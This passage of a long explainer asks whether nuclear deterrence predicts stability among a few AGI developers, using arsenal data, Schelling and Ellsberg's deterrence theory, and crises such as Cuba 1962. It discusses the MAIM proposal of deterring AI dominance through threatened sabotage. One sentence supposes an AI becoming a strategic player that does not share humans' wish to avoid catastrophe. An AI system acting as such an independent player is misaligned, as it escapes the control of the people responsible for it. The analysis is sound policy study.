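# Nuclear deterrence as a model for stability among a few AI developers

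## What does it mean to expect nuclear-style stability among AI developers?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear retaliation. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine states now own them and several are bitter rivals. Some people who write about artificial intelligence draw on this history to suggest that if a handful of governments or companies come to control very advanced AI, fear of retaliation might keep them from attacking one another, as it seems to have done for the nuclear powers. Others use the same history to suggest that rivals could deter each other from building such AI first.

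### The nuclear states and the terms of deterrence

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First nuclear test | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
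|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | not known | 90 | 90 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The US government declassified its stockpile number in 2024, whereas Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) warn in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count for the Federation of American Scientists, that most of the nine nuclear-armed states disclose essentially nothing about the size of their stockpiles. Their totals match SIPRI's, but the same two analysts lead both counts, so the match is not an independent check. The overall distribution is still clear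 enough. Russia and the United States own about 86 per cent of all warheads, and the other seven states have between 60 and 620 each.

Deterrence in general means preventing an action by making the other side expect it to cost more than it gains. Nuclear strategists add some terms of their own. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's weapons before the rival can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage in return; missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker cannot easily find them. When each side has a second-strike capability, whoever attacks can expect its own destruction, and strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD. (Donald Brennan, an American strategist, coined the phrase in 1962 and meant the acronym as an insult.)

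Crisis stability is the absence of a strong incentive to strike first when war seems possible. Two states that hate each other can still have it if neither would gain by going first. Vulnerable bombers parked in the open can create that incentive even when neither state wants a war.

### Who would control AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An AGI controller is a state or company that decides how to train and use an AGI system.

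It was usually clear who controlled nuclear weapons, since states built and kept them. Private companies, by contrast, have developed most AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that in 2023 firms worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. They also report that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed for advanced models. Both figures are dated, but together they suggest that the main actors are likely to be the few companies that train the most capable systems, probably mostly American or Chinese, and the governments with authority over them.

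A government might only regulate its AI companies, or it might run the work itself, as advocates of a new Manhattan Project (the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs) would like. A lightly regulated company is the controller for most purposes, but the state controls a project it runs itself. There could therefore be two controllers, Washington and Beijing, or half a dozen or more, depending on who can actually give orders to whom. Klyman and Piliero doubt that governments have firm control over AI development. They point out that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how, and they accuse Nvidia, the American chip designer, of repeatedly getting round US export controls.

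### From two scorpions to AI policy

The best-known image of nuclear rivalry comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), he likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other, "but only at the risk of his own life".

Oppenheimer's line about the scorpions described a position that he expected the two powers to reach, in which each could end the other's civilization. He did not mean it as reassurance that the scorpions would naturally sit still, though it can sound that way, and he remarked that the prospect "does not tend to make for serenity". He was troubled that the two sides would get there long before anyone could reasonably hope to settle their political quarrel.

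Oppenheimer also argued that past some point, being ahead no longer makes a country much safer, which may matter more for AI than his image of the scorpions. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, and thought this would be small comfort within a decade because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset the Soviets' two-thousandth. Klyman and Piliero say the analogy fails here, among other places, because AI's advantages do not plateau. They assert this without showing it. But if they are right, a controller with a lead of a few years, or perhaps a few months, might have the kind of useful lead that Oppenheimer thought the United States was about to lose.

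Writers on AI policy were already drawing on nuclear history in 2017, when a report by Allen and Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center compared how the US government had managed nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber capabilities and biotechnology. The comparison entered politics after OpenAI released ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI counterpart to the commission that regulates American nuclear plants. These comparisons drew on the control of nuclear technology and hardly at all on deterrence.

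Deterrence has since become more prominent. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth applies Oppenheimer's scorpions both to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and to the United States and China. He writes that everyone would be safer if the rivals slowed down together, but that each keeps racing because it must assume the other could cheat. He suspects that Oppenheimer's image is too hopeful for AI. He reads the Cold War as a repeated game in which rational players settled into stability, but he sees nothing stable about a technology that changes this much within months. He prefers a scene from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but either can make an accident more likely. This is brinkmanship, which means bargaining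 by taking steps that raise a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

Kluth's column is a set of metaphors and offers no evidence about how AI rivals behave. It does show that there is more than one nuclear analogy, since the scorpions and the gasoline are both nuclear images but suggest quite different odds of stability.

### What researchers have used the analogy for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, tries to map the whole literature that draws lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She reviews 43 works. To find them, she searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions,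 and followed up the reference lists of the works she chose. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that didn't engage properly with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing international law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons systems.

She sorts the 43 by the problem they address:

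- **Early development and governance of a transformative technology.** These works go back to the years around 1945. Toby Ord, for instance, studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. He argues that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even under security that tight, and that rival teams would stay close behind the leader. If so, a world with several AGI controllers is more likely than a world with one.
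- **International security and strategy.** This is the home of work on races, deterrence and the balance between rivals. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. They also found that investment in safety can raise the risk, if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model here and also the favourite target, largely because inspectors can count uranium far more easily than they can monitor software. Several authors therefore want to control advanced chips in the way that governments control fissile material.
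- **Domestic safety regulation.** These works look to nuclear power stations for lessons about risk thresholds, outside audits, liability and the reporting of accidents.

Only the security group bears directly on whether rivals would leave each other alone, and Hatz describes just two works in it that apply nuclear deterrence to rivals in advanced AI. She may have missed others, since "deterrence" is not among the search terms she gives as examples. Her selection rules also favour people who already thought the comparison worth pursuing, so the count of 43 is some evidence of the analogy's popularity but very little evidence of its accuracy.

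Hatz's central finding is that much of the work she reviewed uses the nuclear case in ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. This is her reply to critics who think the two are too different for the comparison to help. She grants that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it consists largely of software, that private companies lead it, and that people disagree about its dangers in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. But the nuclear case still provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, which can help people say precisely where AI differs. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, and one author she cites traces this to a Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. That history is relevant to anyone drafting an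 AI treaty around one country's lead. The early nuclear proposals also set a precedent for bold ideas. Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, which makes it easier to at least discuss an international monopoly over AI computing power.

This seems right, but it does not help much with stability. Someone who argues that rival AGI controllers will refrain from attacking each other because nuclear powers have refrained is making a prediction, and that prediction does depend on the two cases being alike, at least in whatever features caused the restraint between nuclear powers. Hatz passes on two further cautions from the works she reviewed. Ord notes that history provides no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

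### Two claims that are easy to run together

The coexistence claim is that several AGI controllers would refrain from attacking each other, as nuclear powers have. Hatz gives the example of a 2022 chapter in which Seth Baum and colleagues suggest that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist in relative peace.

The prevention claim is that rivals can deter each other from racing to a monopoly on superintelligence. In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter a bid for AI dominance.

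Both proposals borrow the logic of MAD, but Baum and colleagues want to deter attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure, while MAIM uses the threat of such attacks as the deterrent. If everyone firmly believed that sabotage would bring ruinous retaliation, this might help coexistence but undermine MAIM, because nobody would believe a threat to sabotage. Rivals could reconcile the two proposals, for example by tolerating attacks on runaway projects and punishing all other attacks, but they would have to agree on which projects count as runaway.

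The claims also call for different evidence. The relevant history for coexistence is how states behaved once both sides had the bomb, while for prevention it is how they behaved while a rival was still trying to get one. The long peace between the superpowers is therefore not evidence for the prevention claim, and the table of arsenals fits that claim somewhat poorly. No rival deterred the United States from acquiring a monopoly in 1945, and the other eight states in the table have built the bomb since then, as did South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. These facts don't settle the matter, because the American project was secret and MAIM's advocates have a different kind of threat in mind.

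### The premises of an argument from the nuclear record

An argument from the nuclear record to AI assumes that the record is good, that identifiable mechanisms made it good, and that those mechanisms would be present with AI. All three premises must be true for the argument to work, and that can be much less likely than any one of them being true. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance, the second 80 per cent if the first is true, and the third 80 per cent if the first two are true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If a premise is false, AI rivals might still be stable for some other reason, but the nuclear record would not be the reason to expect it.

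Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so by that measure the record of deterrence is perfect. It is worse if attacks between nuclear states count. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, after which both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Karim Haggag, the institute's director, regards the conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence. One could equally read it as deterrence succeeding at its most important task, preventing nuclear war. For AI, the stricter measure may be the right one, since even a limited strike on a rival's data centre would contradict the coexistence claim.

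The argument includes a premise about mechanisms because years without nuclear war do not show what prevented it. The cause could be fear of a second strike, treaties, the personal caution of a few leaders, or luck. Each may be part of the explanation, but some give more reason than others to expect similar stability among AI developers, and luck gives none.

Each mechanism has to be checked separately to see whether it would be present with AI. If restraint came from forces that survive an attack, the question is what an AGI controller would have left after losing its data centres. If it came from diminishing returns to a bigger arsenal, Klyman and Piliero's claim about advantages that do not plateau becomes very important. If it came from the fear of death in the people who gave the orders, AI raises the difficulty that Kluth ends on. Scorpions, prisoners and drivers in a game of chicken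 all stand for human beings who face a technology outside themselves, and an AI system that became a player in its own right might not share their wish to avoid catastrophe.

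## How does nuclear deterrence keep armed rivals from attacking?

Strategists worked out most of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the late 1950s, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force. Wohlstetter (1958), a RAND analyst, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that having the bomb does not automatically deter an attack and that the United States would have to keep working at deterrence, as The Defense Post (2024) summarises it. He thought the widespread view that neither superpower would dare to start a war once both had atomic weapons was complacent. A 1959 commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, paraphrased him as holding that a country can count only on the weapons it would have left after an attack. The magazine concluded that American strength had to be overwhelming, which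 is a different point, because an attack on a very large force kept on a few crowded airfields might leave almost nothing.

### The temptation to strike first

Suppose a government in a crisis suspects that its rival is about to attack. If it strikes now, it destroys some of the rival's weapons and suffers damage D1 from the ones that survive. If it waits, the crisis may pass without war or damage, or the rival may attack with its full force and do damage D2. If q is the probability that the rival is about to strike, the expected damage from waiting is q × D2, so striking looks better when q is greater than D1/D2. A government that strikes on this reasoning starts a war that might not have happened in order to avoid the risk of a much worse one.

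Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist, called this threshold the critical risk. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) derived it from the value each side puts on striking first, on suffering the first strike, and on avoiding all-out war. If the threshold is low, even an ambiguous radar report could make an attack look rational, and Ellsberg noted that any warning system occasionally produces such reports.

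As an illustration, imagine a rival has 100 warheads, each of which does one unit of damage. If only 10 would survive a first strike, D1 is 10 and D2 is 100, so a government would prefer to strike as soon as it put the chance of an attack above 10 per cent. If 90 would survive, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack, even though the rival's arsenal is the same size.

A government may suffer harm even without all-out war, for example by losing a limited war or facing a revolt at home. Ellsberg's full formula includes this harm as D0, which makes the threshold (D1 − D0)/(D2 − D0). The table keeps the same invented warheads and sets D0 first at 0 and then at 5.

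| Rival's warheads that would survive, of 100 | Threshold when D0 = 0 | Threshold when D0 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 5% |
| 50 | 50% | about 47% |
| 90 | 90% | about 89% |

A fairly mild misfortune halves a government's threshold for attacking if its rival's weapons are vulnerable, but barely matters if they are secure.

Assuming that every warhead does equal damage probably understates how well small arsenals deter. Ten warheads on a country's ten largest cities would do far more than a tenth of the harm of a hundred. If ten surviving warheads could do half the harm of the original hundred, the threshold would be 50 per cent, even though the first strike had destroyed nine-tenths of the arsenal. Oppenheimer's remark about the twenty-thousandth bomb relies on the same diminishing returns.

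### Safer weapons and calmer rivals

Ellsberg's main remedy was to replace vulnerable weapons with submarines, mobile or hardened missiles, and bombers kept in the air. These increase D1, the damage the other side would suffer if it struck first, without making their owner's first strike much more effective. Dispersal has a similar effect because an attacker must find and hit more targets. As D1 approaches D2, the damage that side would suffer if it were struck first, the threshold probability of attack that would justify striking first approaches 100 per cent. If the two are equal, even a government certain of an attack would gain nothing by striking first.

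Thomas Schelling, whose image of a gasoline-soaked room Kluth borrowed, also concluded that the number of weapons matters less than how many would survive an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) observes that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. He considers a balance stable only when both sides have a second-strike capability.

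Extra weapons can weaken deterrence. Ellsberg considered a plan to put slow, unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The Soviets could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation. But they would considerably strengthen an American first strike, giving the Soviets more to fear from waiting. The plan would therefore lower the Soviet threshold and might also raise the Soviet estimate of q.

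Cuts in weapons can reduce stability for the same reason. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. They found no undue instability in the superpower forces of the time, but warned that reductions alone would do little for stability and might even reduce it, because the type and basing of weapons matter more than the total. Suppose a state has 60 warheads at bases that an attacker could destroy and 40 on submarines that it could not. The rival's threshold is 40 per cent. If the state halves its arsenal by scrapping 35 submarine warheads and 15 at the bases, the threshold falls to 5/50, or 10 per cent.

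This has some counterintuitive implications. In Schelling's account, a weapon that can kill only civilians is "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first, whereas a weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles tempts its owner to strike first. Protecting missiles makes the balance more stable, but protecting cities may not, because defences good enough to stop a weakened retaliation would lower D1. This concern was one reason for the ABM Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited such defences.

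### How fear feeds on fear

The threshold assumes a fixed q, but q depends on what the rival fears, and the rival's fear depends on q. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could get caught in this circle. His example in the book is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so on.

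Schelling's first answer is reassuring. Suppose each of two armed men thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will shoot simply because he prefers to, and each would shoot only if that chance were above 50 per cent. Neither is frightened enough to shoot. If both know this, further layers of "he thinks that I think" give neither man a reason to shoot. In Schelling's model, either the basic danger is enough to make one man attack, and then both try to, or both still choose to hold fire.

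The spiral appears when the players don't just calculate from known odds. If they are nervous, each man's visible fear makes the other more likely to shoot. If they rely on an imperfect warning system, it can mistake seagulls for bombers or the reverse, and for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence before it "retaliates". This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has good reason to lower its own standard of evidence too.

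A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the risk of attack depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side would have a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake if it did not fear the other, and fear adds half of the other's chance. Both chances settle at 4 per cent. If fear adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, both settle at 20 per cent. A government that would attack on purpose once the other's chance passed 10 per cent would then do so, even though only the strength of the reaction had changed.

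Submarines and dispersal raise the threshold and give a government time to wait for better evidence, since it doesn't have to use its weapons at once or lose them. Each side may therefore want the other to feel secure. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and says that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

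### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Secure weapons remove the advantage of going first, but they do not explain why anyone would believe a threat to use them. Retaliation after a nuclear attack would not bring back a single city. The difficulty is worse for a threat to answer some smaller aggression with nuclear war, since the country that carries it out may bring on its own destruction. As The India Forum (2025) recounts, the American threat of a massive first strike lost credibility once the Soviet Union could strike back. (Ellsberg recalled 600 million deaths as one of the rough estimates for the war plans of those days.)

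A country can make its threat more credible by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out. American troops in Europe served as a trip wire, because a Soviet attack would involve them whether or not American leaders still wanted to fight. The drawback is that if the other side misjudges the commitment, or cannot stop its own forces in time, the country that made the threat has to go to war or lose its credibility.

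Schelling's alternative was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government conveys that war may follow and that it cannot be sure of preventing it. The uncertainty has to come from something outside its control, such as a false alarm, a panicking commander or a misread signal. If a leader says only that he might retaliate and keeps the decision to himself, the other side may guess that he will back down. Sending troops into a confused situation creates a real danger of war, even if both governments badly want to avoid it.

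Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope with uncertain footing, where someone may slip and drag down the rival tied to him. Because the fall need not be deliberate, brinkmanship can put pressure on an opponent who would dismiss a threat to jump. A small force can put pressure on a large one in the same way. Even if it has no hope of winning a limited war, fighting one exposes both sides to some chance of a much larger war.

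The more a side stands to gain, the more risk it will accept. Suppose, again for illustration, that yielding is worth 0, winning the dispute is worth S, and nuclear war is worth −100. If the chance of war is r, standing firm is worth (1 − r) × S − r × 100, assuming the other side eventually gives way if war is avoided. Standing firm is therefore better than yielding as long as r is below S/(S + 100). For a stake worth 10, the limit is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. For a stake worth 30, it is 30/130, or about 23 per cent. If the risk climbs to 15 per cent and both sides know it, the side with the smaller stake should already have given in.

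In practice neither side knows the other's stake or the size of the risk. A contest can also last much longer than either side would have accepted at the start. Schelling imagines one side exposing both to a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week until the other complies. A side that judged the whole contest in advance would accept at most nine weeks for the stake worth 10, and 26 weeks for the stake worth 30. But after nine safe weeks the past risk no longer matters, so the side faces the same choice about the tenth week as it did about the first.

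Schelling also distinguishes deterrence from compellent threats, which aim to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. A driver can deter others from using a road by parking across it and leaving them to decide whether to collide, but a driver who wants a parked car to move has to start driving at it. Compelling is usually harder because the threatener has to start the punishment or create the risk, and keep it up until the opponent complies. A threat meant to make a rival halt an AI project already under way would be compellent.

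### Leaders who are not reliably rational

If leaders are fully rational and keep control of their weapons, it is unclear where the chance in Schelling's threat comes from. Robert Powell, a political scientist who developed the mathematics of brinkmanship, argued that a limited strike should always stay limited when both sides have invulnerable forces and choose every escalation rationally. The threat that leaves something to chance then depends on an accident or an irrational act.

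In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott accept as entirely plausible that nuclear threats depend on irrational acts. They point out that an accident does not start a war by itself unless someone has built a doomsday machine, because a leader still has to decide how to respond. That leader may overreact to a chance event, lose self-control after a humiliation, or misread an action that the rival's government never ordered. Each side knows this about the other, and in their view the fear that a rival will choose irrationally gives a nuclear threat its force, even when retaliation is certain.

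Leaders therefore don't have to calculate expected damage to be deterred, which answers the broader objection that deterrence theory fails because real leaders make no such calculation. A leader who has never heard of D1 and D2 can still see that a nuclear war would destroy everything he governs, and can be deterred by that alone.

The reply is good when waiting is safe, but much weaker when weapons are vulnerable, because a frightened leader may then conclude that striking first is the only way to limit the disaster. Fear of a rival's temper may likewise make an opponent back down, or it may convince him that war is coming and he had better start it. Ellsberg listed impulsive behaviour, poor coordination and unauthorised action by subordinates among the ways deterrence could fail. He thought leaders would take more care to prevent accidents and hasty decisions when an attack looked clearly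 worse than waiting, but more care does not rule them out.

### The stability–instability paradox

If deterrence works and each side is confident that the other will not start an all-out war, smaller fights may become easier to start. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, set out this idea in a 1965 essay, and it became known as the stability–instability paradox. If neither side would answer a border raid or a proxy war with nuclear weapons, either side can start one with little to fear beyond the ordinary losses of fighting. Robert Jervis, the political scientist most closely associated with the theory of the nuclear revolution, held that mutual vulnerability had transformed relations between great powers. In Pauly and McDermott's account of the theory, nuclear weapons changed how states compete without ending the competition.

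The stability-instability paradox conflicts with brinkmanship, though perhaps only in degree. Snyder's mechanism works best if small fights reliably stay small, while Schelling's works only if there is some risk that they escalate. Suppose a raid would bring a net gain of 2 if it stayed limited and a loss of 100 if it led to all-out war. The raid is worthwhile if the chance of escalation is below 2/102, or about 2 per cent. A government will therefore go ahead if it puts the chance at 1 per cent, but not if it puts it at 5 per cent.

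A small risk of escalation discourages small wars, but it does so because any of them could become a large one. The risk also accumulates. If each of ten raids has an independent 1 per cent chance of escalating to all-out war, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent, even if every raid looked worthwhile when it was ordered. India may have been confident in this way that the risk was worth taking when it struck Pakistani bases in May 2025.

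### What the theory requires

Nuclear forces deter an attack only if enough weapons, commanders and communications would survive it to launch a retaliatory strike. Missiles in an undamaged submarine would not deter an attacker who could kill everyone with the authority to order their launch or cut every link to the crew. The surviving weapons must also be able to get through the attacker's remaining defences.

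The rival has to know that these forces exist, since a secret ability to retaliate deters no one. It does not need to know where they are, and the location of submarines should stay secret. Schelling adds that a state planning no surprise attack should want its rival to be able to see that it is not preparing one. He took this point from President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual inspection from the air. Aerial photographs can show bombers on a runway, but not the instructions that tell a commander how much evidence to demand before launching them.

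Retaliation also requires the victim to know who attacked. Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian scholar, on the danger that a third party might deliberately provoke a war between two suspicious rivals by an act that can't be clearly traced to anyone. Deterrence is weak against an attacker who expects someone else to be blamed, and the two rivals may destroy each other over something neither did.

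Deterrence works only if the leaders who decide on war value what the other side threatens to destroy, and the other side believes that they do. D1 and D2 measure damage as the decision-maker sees it. A ruler who expected to survive the war in a shelter, or who thought his cause worth the loss of his country, might consider the damage from the same hundred warheads minor.

Finally, each side needs control over its own weapons. A deterrent threat includes a promise, usually unspoken, that the punishment will not come if the other side behaves. This is true even of brinkmanship, which exploits imperfect control. Schelling's slope works as a threat because stepping back makes a fall less likely. If a commander might launch without orders, or a machine might fire on a false alarm no matter how peaceful the rival is, restraint does less to protect the rival, and the rival has more reason to strike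 first.

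## What happened when nuclear-armed states confronted each other?

If the theory is right, two states that can destroy each other should avoid all-out war but may still threaten each other and fight over smaller things. The table lists the main confrontations so far, with deaths only from direct fighting between two nuclear-armed sides. Political scientists usually reserve the word "war" for fighting that kills at least 1,000 combatants, so of these confrontations they normally count only Kargil as a war.

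| Confrontation | Length | Deaths in direct fighting | Above 1,000 battle deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | 13 days | 1 | No |
| China and the Soviet Union, 1969 | about 7 months | 31 Soviet dead in the first clash, total unknown | Probably not |
| US alert, October 1973 | a few days | none | No |
| Kargil, 1999 | over 2 months | about 1,000 or more, disputed | Usually counted as yes |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | about 10 months | some from shelling, no battle | No |
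| India and Pakistan, 2019 | a few days | few | No |
| India and China, 2020 | several weeks | more than 20 | No |
| Russia and NATO over Ukraine | since 2022 | no acknowledged battle | No |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | 4 days | under 200, with civilians | No |

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by political scientist Christopher Clary, identifies only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states: 1969, 1999 and 2025. It excludes the 2020 clashes between India and China because nobody used firearms. Most of those killed died from beatings, falls or exposure to the cold.

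These confrontations may have ended because leaders feared nuclear retaliation, because one side was losing or expected to lose a conventional fight, because outsiders stepped in, or because both sides had limited aims. These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because leaders who back down do not always tell the truth about why.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy was concerned about missiles so close to the American coast and about his own credibility, since he had publicly warned against them. The Soviet Union and Cuba claimed that Moscow sent the missiles mainly to defend Cuba. The US government later released files on Operation Mongoose, its covert campaign against Cuba after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute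 in Washington that publishes declassified documents, these files support that claim.

The United States had many more nuclear weapons that could reach its rival than the Soviet Union did, and its forces in the Caribbean were far stronger. But The Moscow Times (2012) reports that Kennedy did not know 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, ready to resist an invasion. The troops had short-range nuclear weapons.

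Kennedy's advisers disagreed about what to do. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, kept a tally of their first positions under the headings "Blockade" and "Strike", which the National Security Archive (2012) has published. The president chose the blockade. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. By his brother's account, though, the president's worst minutes came when he learned that the navy had used depth charges on Soviet submarines. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) quotes the description: "His hand went up to his face & covered his mouth". (One of those submarines, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo.)

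On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In a cable that AwesomeStories quotes, Dobrynin reported him as saying that the United States would remove the Cuban bases, by bombing them as a last resort. According to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, Robert Kennedy also offered a trade. The Soviet Union would take its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States would later take its Jupiter nuclear missiles out of Turkey, provided Moscow kept this secret. In public, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, got only a vague American promise not to invade Cuba.

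Khrushchev tried to confirm the trade in a private letter. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, the Kennedys decided to leave no paper trail, and the president misled three of his predecessors about the deal. He told Harry Truman that he had rejected the Soviet demand to remove the missiles from Turkey. His government then had to persuade both Turkey and Italy to give up their Jupiter missiles, as Burr and Nuti recount in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The National Security Archive dates the first authoritative American admission of the deal to a conference in Moscow in January 1989.

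For 26 years, the official American story of the Cuban missile crisis was that Khrushchev had backed down in return for very little. People who learned about brinkmanship from that story learned that firmness wins. The fuller record suggests that both leaders wanted a way out because they feared nuclear war, and that they found it in a trade. Khrushchev probably had to make the visible concession because his forces were weaker locally. But if he mainly wanted to protect Cuba, the American promise not to invade was worth something to him, and his aims were limited enough for the United States to satisfy.

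### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. In nearly two hours of fighting, the Chinese killed 31 guards and wounded 14. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study for the US Defense Department that draws on Chinese and Russian sources, describes the disputed islands as strategically meaningless. Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, wanted to show that China would resist the Soviet forces massing along the border, but the Soviet leaders saw the ambush as plain aggression. On 15 March the two sides fought there again with much larger forces, and several more clashes followed.

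When China attacked Soviet forces in 1969, it had tested its first nuclear device less than five years earlier, while the Soviet Union had about as many nuclear missiles and bombers as the United States. China had the world's largest army, but the Soviets had an overwhelming advantage in technology, according to The National Interest's *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War*. Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on China's decision to attack, and that its own small arsenal made it neither bolder nor more cautious, although one would expect a state in its position to be careful.

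After the March fighting, the Soviet government offered talks while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities. Documents from the National Security Archive show that American analysts also noted a nuclear threat in an unofficial Soviet radio broadcast that month. The Chinese leaders dismissed these threats until 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. Gerson thinks the Chinese probably reasoned that Washington would not have publicised the enquiries unless the danger was real.

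The death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh in early September gave the Chinese and Soviet premiers an occasion to make contact, according to the Hoover Institution, and China soon agreed to negotiate. But its leaders were so afraid by then that they suspected the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao and others left Beijing in mid-October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. The talks opened that month, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) dates the end of the nuclear crisis to their opening, although the two countries took more than a decade to reach a conclusive settlement.

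Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, and fear of a Soviet strike seems the best explanation for why China agreed to negotiate. But deterrence was not mutual, because Chinese leaders did not trust their few bombs to deter anyone. They relied on the threat of a long conventional "People's War", so the size of China's army may have done more than its nuclear arsenal to hold the Soviets back. The case also shows the spiral of fear that Schelling described. Moscow wanted China to believe its threats, and the frightened Chinese government put its missiles on alert.

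Papers released by the National Security Archive (2001) show that American officials had speculated that Moscow might attack China's nuclear sites. One official warned a Soviet diplomat that a junior lieutenant's mistake could widen the conflict. A Chinese writer has gone further, claiming that Washington threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear attack if it struck China, and that the 1969 border dispute killed over 1,000 people. Farley quotes a report of both claims in *1969 Sino-Soviet War*. If that death toll were right, the dispute would count as a war, but Gerson thinks nobody yet knows the total.

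### Two crises over other countries' wars

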